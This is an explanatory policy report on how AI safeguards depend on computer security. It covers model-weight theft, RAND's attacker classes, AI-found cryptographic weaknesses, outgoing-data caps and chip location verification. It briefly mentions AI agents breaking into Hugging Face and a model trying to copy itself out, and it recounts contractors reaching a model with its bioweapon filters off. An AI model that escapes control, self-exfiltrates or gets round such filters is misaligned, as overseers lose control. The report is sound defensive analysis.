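# How AI governance depends on computer security

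## What AI safeguards ask of computers, and what it means for attackers to win

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it relies on computer security. For example, a developer that judges a new model too dangerous to distribute can keep it on its own servers and let customers query it over the internet. The developer can then refuse some requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. These controls all depend on nobody else having a copy of the model.

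A copy would consist mainly of the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only to run the model, not to train it, and works under none of the developer's restrictions. At least one of the most capable models of its day has already leaked, and nobody can undo such a leak.

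Other safeguards make other demands on computers:

- Rules on release, licensing and export assume that developers can keep weights secret.
- Location checks on exported chips, the subject of the US Chip Security Act, assume that smugglers cannot make a chip report a false position.
- Remote attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it runs, assumes that nobody can extract the key inside the chip.
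- Licences and off-switches in chips assume that nobody steals the issuer's keys or disables the circuit.
- Reporting of training runs to governments assumes honest records at developers and cloud companies.
- Nuclear weapons inspection, a close precedent, has to work with measuring equipment that neither side trusts.
- An AI treaty would need comparable checks inside data centres, on machines that the inspected party owns.
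- Regulators and testing institutes gather secrets from many companies, so their own computers become targets.
- Incident reporting, which the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face put to the test, assumes that someone notices the incident.
- Deterrence by sabotage, in which states threaten to disable one another's AI projects, needs the target's security to be weak.
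- Controls on factories, buildings and people, and ordinary legal duties, need comparatively little computer security.

### Compute, keys and trust

Several of these safeguards concern *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. Regulators measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute: large training runs need buildings that are easy to spot and use a lot of power, governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it attaches extra duties to such models. But Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an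 independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report.

Other safeguards depend on digital signatures, which let a computer check where a message or software came from. The signer holds a secret number, the *signing key*. Everyone else can have the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A chip might store its manufacturer's public key and run only software that carries a valid signature. Whoever steals the signing key can sign anything, and the chip will accept it. Nothing in the chip checks the public key itself, because that key is the *root of trust*, the component or key that a system assumes is trustworthy and that all its other checks depend on.

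Whether such an arrangement is secure depends on the *threat model*, a description of who might attack, with what resources and from what starting point. Encryption that stops a burglar from reading a stolen disk does little against an employee who knows the password.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts in security and AI and sorted attacks into five *operational capacities*, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind each. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 should stop an OC3 operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from model weights to research know-how and keeps the same classes.

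| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far less money but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
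| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND is less confident that the higher security levels would stop the attackers they are meant for. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations, and RAND judged even that weaker standard unattainable in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

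Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt on a system independently has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they spread these over many targets.

### Degrees of defeat

*Offense dominance* means that a capable attacker can usually break into any computer system worth attacking, for less than the break-in is worth. The definition includes cost because a safeguard need not be unbreakable if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. RAND pointed out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays only the marginal cost of using them again, so the full cost of developing an attack overstates what the next one would cost that state.

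Attackers can defeat a safeguard to different degrees. Consider a regulator's database of training runs. With *loss of secrecy*, outsiders can read the database. This harms companies, but the entries are still true and the regulator can still act on them. With *loss of integrity*, attackers can also forge records and signatures, so a developer could understate the size of a training run to put it below the legal threshold. With *loss of detection*, nobody notices either intrusion, and the regulator keeps trusting false entries. This report uses these degrees as a working distinction for comparing safeguards, but they are not a standard scale in computer security, where the usual triad is confidentiality, integrity and availability.

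The first degree can quickly turn into the second, because a signing key is itself a secret, and an attacker who can only read files can forge signatures after reading the right one. The third, going undetected, is common among strong attackers. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This matters for Ansari's proposal that governance hardware need only be tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Under that proposal the hardware has to do less, but the inspectors have to do more, because they must find the traces of tampering.

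The severity of a break depends on how many chips it affects, as well as how completely it defeats the safeguard on each one. If an attacker must open each chip in a laboratory to disable its licence check, disabling ten thousand chips takes ten thousand operations. A cheat could manage a few dozen, and a treaty might survive that. If one forged software update disables the check on every chip of that design, the attacker has achieved a *class break*, a single compromise that works against every unit. The attacker has to find the flaw only once, so the effort per chip falls towards zero as the number of chips grows.

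Breaks this widespread have already happened in ordinary computing. RAND's examples include the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the destructive program NotPetya, which did damage estimated at more than $10 billion. Flaws in widely used software are harder to find than flaws in one company's website. States still invest in finding them because they can use the same flaw in many operations, though each use risks exposing it.

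### Attack and defence in late 2026

AI has made part of that search much cheaper. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a US standards contest. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs to find, develop and verify an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its full-size keys remain impractical to attack. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

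The price matters for the attacker classes because $100,000 lies between the budgets of OC2 and OC3. RAND's scale ties capability to the number and skill of the people involved. If a model supplies the skill, a small team with access to it can buy results that used to require a larger team.

RSA, a much older scheme, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The largest such number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that this record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, first at 862 bits and then at 896. Weis (2026) published the 896-bit number's factors, found with Claude, in *RSA-896*. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the second factorization took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor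 working for a year). The advance came from adapting existing software to faster hardware, with no new mathematics.

Each of these efforts broke a single key. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit key, the common size today, about 35 billion times as much. These are order-of-magnitude figures for known methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys. Breaking even one old key is a class break if a manufacturer signs all its software with it.

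A weakness in the mathematics itself would have even wider effects. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised readers to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks and a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes built to resist quantum computers. The findings do not affect the US standards for those newer schemes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat, although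 researchers expected the attacks to improve.

Most break-ins exploit faulty software or careless people rather than weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software the company tried. It gave no comparable figure for automated repair, but it did report that models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, confirm and fix them struggle to keep pace. Its work on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key, gives some idea of the imbalance. The model took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of the cipher, and two researchers then took nearly a month to gain confidence that the method was correct.

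A fix must also be installed on the machines that need it. One of RAND's examples from before the current AI models is the SamSam ransomware, which between 2015 and 2018 exploited flaws that had been publicly known since 2010 to 2012. Automated scans in 2024 still found known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40% of websites.

### Who gains in the long run

Anthropic expects AI to make the world more secure in the end, and there are good reasons to think so. Researchers can use the same models to find weaknesses in a new scheme and warn its designers before anyone depends on it, as Anthropic did with HAWK. The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size restores the lost strength, though it sacrifices the efficiency that made the scheme attractive. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent cryptographer added that ciphers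 such as AES look robust because their designers made them so messy to untangle. The new attack on AES covers only 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling and would require 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, far more than is practical. The timing is also fortunate, because the internet was already replacing its older public-key schemes.

The same cryptographer was less sure about public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures. It relies on a handful of mathematical problems, and too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. The schemes now replacing the older ones have had even less time to be studied. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers examined a separate result from Anthropic, a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind several of the new standards. They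 found that the attack needs far too much computing power to threaten those standards, and recommended continuing the transition. They also thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the attack soon, and advised building systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

That advice is hard to follow for some AI safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027, but a chip that has left the factory may have no way to migrate. Ansari describes a proposed licensing design that checks each licence with elliptic-curve circuitry and stores its public keys in memory that the manufacturer fixes permanently. If elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, the licence check will fail on every such chip in the field.

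Attackers may therefore benefit first and defenders later. Better tools could make computers much safer within a decade, but they wouldn't recover model weights that someone copied in 2027. Nor would they protect the encrypted messages that adversaries, as the NSA warned, are already collecting to read once they can. When a failure is irreversible, security during the transition matters more than whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in the long run.

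The evidence from 2026 does not show that offense dominates, because finding a flaw cheaply is easier than reliably getting through several independent layers of defence. But it is strong enough that nobody should assume a safeguard's computers are secure. Four questions apply to each safeguard. The first is what exactly must be protected, whether the secrecy of a key, the truth of a record, or the trace that an intruder leaves. The second is whom it must be protected against, from a smuggler or a disgruntled employee up to an OC5 state. The third is whether one break would scale to every chip, company or treaty partner. The fourth is whether anyone would notice in time to act.

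## Keeping model weights secret for release, licensing and export rules

A developer can limit who may use a dangerous model. A safety framework or licence can permit release only with safeguards in place, and an export control can forbid sending the model to certain countries. These rules control access as long as the developer, which has to obey the law, holds the only copy of the weights. A thief who steals the weights can ignore the rules and, because weights are a file, give copies to anyone.

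### What each rule loses

The best-known recent case of restricted release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to offer it to the public. Under the arrangement described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access in April to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The restriction gave defenders a head start, since Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long.

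A stolen copy running outside Anthropic's service would end that head start. The same problem applies to later models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic later gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold the public Claude Fable 5, a version with extra protections. In October 2026, it opened its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted security professionals, at three levels of access. If people who would fail the vetting can get the weights some other way, the vetting won't keep those capabilities from them.

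Safety frameworks are companies' published rules about the protections a model needs before they release it. In a report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Some of these safeguards make the model harder to misuse, and others protect the weights. The safeguards against misuse no longer apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

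A government licence would have the same weakness. A regulator can fine a licensed developer or withdraw its licence, but these penalties don't apply to a thief, who has no licence. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of the most capable models to have adequate cybersecurity. The United States has chosen a milder measure than a licence. R&D World (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that sets up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models before release if they score high enough on a classified test of cyber capability. The weights already exist during those 30 days, so a thief could take them before anyone has decided whether the model is safe to release.

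In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It exempted *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting a model when foreign buyers can download a better one for free. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

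The rule's withdrawal affected exporters more than spies. An export licence governs transfers that a company intends to make, so it does not stop an intelligence service from copying weights from a server in California. Even if the rule had survived, it would have needed secure servers to achieve its purpose.

### What it would take to keep the weights

Most later work on the problem starts from a 2024 RAND report that lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority. Many have little to do with hacking in the usual sense, such as bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so good encryption on the main server does not help if a less secure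 copy of the weights is stored elsewhere. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

Each of RAND's five security levels adds measures to the one before. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires them to work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and maintains two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and supervision of everyone who enters, and weights not in production use must be stored on a network with no outside connection. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought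 a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from laboratories, government and industry, has been trying since March 2025 to turn the top level, SL5, into something a company could build. Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said in the talk *Security* that it aimed to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years. The group's first draft standard, dated March 2026, sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

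The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private network with no external connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, which hold the protected models and run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively in an enclave. At least two authorised people must be present in any secure area, and visitors need a constant escort. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave each enclave.

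The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and postpones measures aimed specifically at an AI model that tries to copy itself out. It leaves unresolved whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. According to the draft, today's defences against maliciously crafted data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and current AI chips lack some of the protections SL5 requires.

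For release rules, the biggest gap in the proposed network is that no part of it is publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a laboratory whose models do AI research internally and no longer get most of their value from customers. In Project Glasswing, dozens of organisations send requests to the model from outside. A company could not run that service from the proposed network, so the models it shares with partners would need some other, probably weaker, arrangement.

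Government standards are at an early stage too. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, put the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. Soon afterwards it published a draft analysis of AI data centre security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the analysis identifies threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations.

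### What a limit on outgoing traffic buys

The cap on outgoing data is one of the few measures that could work even after everything else has failed. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to copy them over a network is the size divided by the speed. Copying takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

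The model's legitimate output has to pass through the same limit. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, which gives the following trade-off:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Text that fits through in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 27 billion tokens |
| 2 megabits per second | 93 days | 5.4 billion tokens |
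| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 270 million tokens |

A hardware limit of this kind slows the theft even if nobody notices it. An attacker who could exploit an unknown flaw in every program on the network would still need 18.5 days to get the weights out, which gives the defenders a chance to spot the traffic. The limit also applies to insiders who try to send the weights out over the network.

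Limiting output protects the weights only if they are much larger than the output that has to leave, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. Two terabytes of weights hold about as much data as 500 billion tokens of text. A few hundred researchers could work comfortably within 27 billion tokens a day, but a public service that sends its customers a trillion tokens a day is already sending out twice the size of the weights. This may explain part of a heated argument among the experts RAND consulted. Some thought output limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views could be right for different uses of a model.

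The limit has other weaknesses. If a thief accepts a slightly worse copy, compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the transfer time from 18.5 days to less than five. Someone could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, so the limit has to be combined with searches and guards. The limit also makes legitimate transfers harder. Companies that train one model across several sites would have to carry data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which may rule out such training altogether, according to the draft.

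### What the laboratories claim

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that they included restrictions on outgoing network traffic. The plans on Anthropic's page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, also include temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's list for SL3 includes similar measures.

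The attackers the policy excludes are as important as its security measures. An earlier version, as Anthropic summarised it, tested ASL-3 security against attackers who do not work for a state. Its detailed terms also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that develop new attacks for a particular target. Days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic widened its explicit exclusion of insiders from highly sophisticated ones working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

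In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. The company kept its existing protections. It argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and it says in the policy that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It now publishes a safety roadmap with non-binding goals. Anthropic removes some details of its current protections from the public version to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how strong those protections are.

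The other leading laboratories had promised less in 2025. Nevo noted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, blamed incentives. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Anthropic's reason for not adopting SL4 unilaterally is much the same.

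None of these commitments covers a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nevo judged in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against such an operation. A rule that relies on secret weights therefore has some protection against criminals and ordinary employees, but little protection that anyone can vouch for against the governments with the most to gain.

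### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

By early 2024, RAND knew of one certain leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and one arguable leak, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither required a break-in at the developer. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer, whose employee posted it. Restricted release is much weaker when the recipients get the weights themselves.

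Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview but kept the weights to itself. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on the chat platform Discord got in without permission on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access when the press reported the story about two weeks later, but it reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

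Anthropic's own risk report describes an episode from the same period, which may be the same one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that identifies a customer to the service. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

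These cases show the advantage of keeping the weights on the developer's servers, because Anthropic could cut the users off once it found out, which nobody could do after LLaMA leaked. But the contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. People with modest resources and a little legitimate access had got around the restriction without Anthropic noticing. A state that wanted the weights would try harder to stay hidden, and most such operations never become public, so the shortage of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

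### Capability that leaks while the weights stay put

A competitor can learn from a model without stealing it. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and an ordinary customer account is enough to begin. RAND included it among the 38 attack vectors, although its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues treat a protected model's outputs as assets to guard, partly because of distillation.

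In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), cites a US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

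Secure servers don't stop customers from saving the answers of a model on general sale. Restricted release gives some protection, because a company can watch 50 vetted organisations more closely than millions of customers. It also limits how much output a competitor can collect.

Research ideas can leak with even less data. In their July 2026 report on protecting them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain a laboratory's techniques and design know-how. Some ideas fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a cap on outgoing data would do little to prevent leaks. The experts consulted for the report rated getting information from people, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the higher security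 levels, this means isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which many would find hard to accept.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a competitor that steals a year's worth of these algorithmic improvements can train an equally good model with little more than a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. It still has to gather data and pay for the training, so the theft does harm more slowly than a theft of weights. The harm may also last longer, since the same ideas can improve the competitor's next model. Stealing weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

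### How much control a theft ends

The usual argument for protecting weights is that theft ends control over a model. This is largely true of the stolen copy, and the thief can probably work out the model's design from the weights if it is not already known. But running the model still takes chips. Holding 2 terabytes of weights requires at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many, but a government supplying its whole administration, or a company selling the model to millions of people, would need data centres full of them.

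Control over chips therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but it does not prevent a few dangerous uses. Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 in usage, which many groups could afford, and one running copy of a model may be enough for cyberattacks of that kind.

A stolen model also becomes outdated as newer models are released. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median interval between a leading laboratory's major releases at 49 days in 2026. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a better measure of how long secrecy matters, because few people have a reason to steal a closed model once an equally capable one is free to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with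 the United States. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

If Epoch AI's estimate applies to Mythos Preview, keeping its weights secret was worth roughly half a year. The estimate is rough and could understate the value of secrecy, because public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a stronger model that it calls exploratory and does not intend to release. A thief who took such a model could gain more than the public gap suggests. Public comparisons also leave out models that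 governments train for themselves. Anthropic has argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security service, and better security at American companies would not prevent that.

The gap also gives a way to set the limit on outgoing data. If a 2-terabyte model stays ahead of open-weight models for three months, a limit of 10 megabits per second is too loose, because an undetected thief could copy the weights in less than three weeks. The limit would have to be about 2 megabits per second for copying to take three months. Under the withdrawn export rule, which exempted models behind the best open-weight model, a three-month gap would have meant that many models needed a licence only briefly.

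A stolen model loses commercial value faster than it becomes less dangerous. A model stolen in April can still be used in December to find any unpatched flaw within its capabilities. A few months of secrecy therefore help protect software, because Glasswing's partners can use the time to fix the flaws the model finds. They help much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and protective equipment can take years to reach the people who need them.

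## The Chip Security Act and the location of exported chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights because someone has to buy and ship them, while a thief can copy weights over a network. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has no reliable way to follow a chip after the first legal sale. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require some check that exported chips have not reached China. One kind of check uses signals between the chip and a distant server, and it works only if a key, the server and a database all stay secure.

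### How many chips reach China

The best estimates of total chip smuggling are for 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled chips into China that year, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, puts the figure at 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, has estimated that smuggled chips provide between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity.

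More recent evidence comes from individual cases listed in a March 2026 letter from the bill's sponsors, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). Prosecutors had just charged employees of the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Investigators were also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, though that figure covers all its imports, not just any chips that were diverted.

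Smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

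### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It originally gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip sold abroad. A marked-up draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and let exporters use methods other than electronic tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Huizenga's office reported the vote as 42–0 in *UNANIMOUS*.

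Under the committee's text, Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one mechanism is enough and that Commerce decides which. Huizenga set out the options in a revised version that he offered for the House defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026):

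- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them, or by another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- location signals exchanged with a trusted server, using software or firmware (the low-level software built into a device)
- any other method that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip

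The June version is weaker than the committee's in some respects. The committee's text required Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or shows signs of tampering. The June text made this optional by changing "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include". It also ties the mechanisms to the recommendations of a new study, due after 210 days, and lets Commerce waive the rules if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

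Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though it could decide not to. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic rule would be due in December 2027, and any stronger one might not come until late 2030. Rehman argues that even December 2027 is too late and wants Commerce to act well before its deadlines.

By 4 December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which version of the reporting duty would survive. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy had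 already objected to the bill in July.

### How a delay gives a distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track these chips. Its signals often fail to get through data centre walls, and a smuggler can fake them. Most proposals for remote checks rely on the time a message takes to travel:

1. A *landmark server*, a computer at a known position, sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
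2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the signer could have been.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the signer. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the signer within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

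Suppose Commerce has approved a chip for a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The device that signed the reply must be within 400 kilometres of the server. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. The timing therefore rules out China, but it doesn't identify the building the chip is in.

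Radio waves in air travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could answer within 10 milliseconds from 1,500 kilometres away. A strict check should use that higher speed. Using it doesn't change the result in the Malaysian example, because even a radio reply from Hainan would take more than 13 milliseconds.

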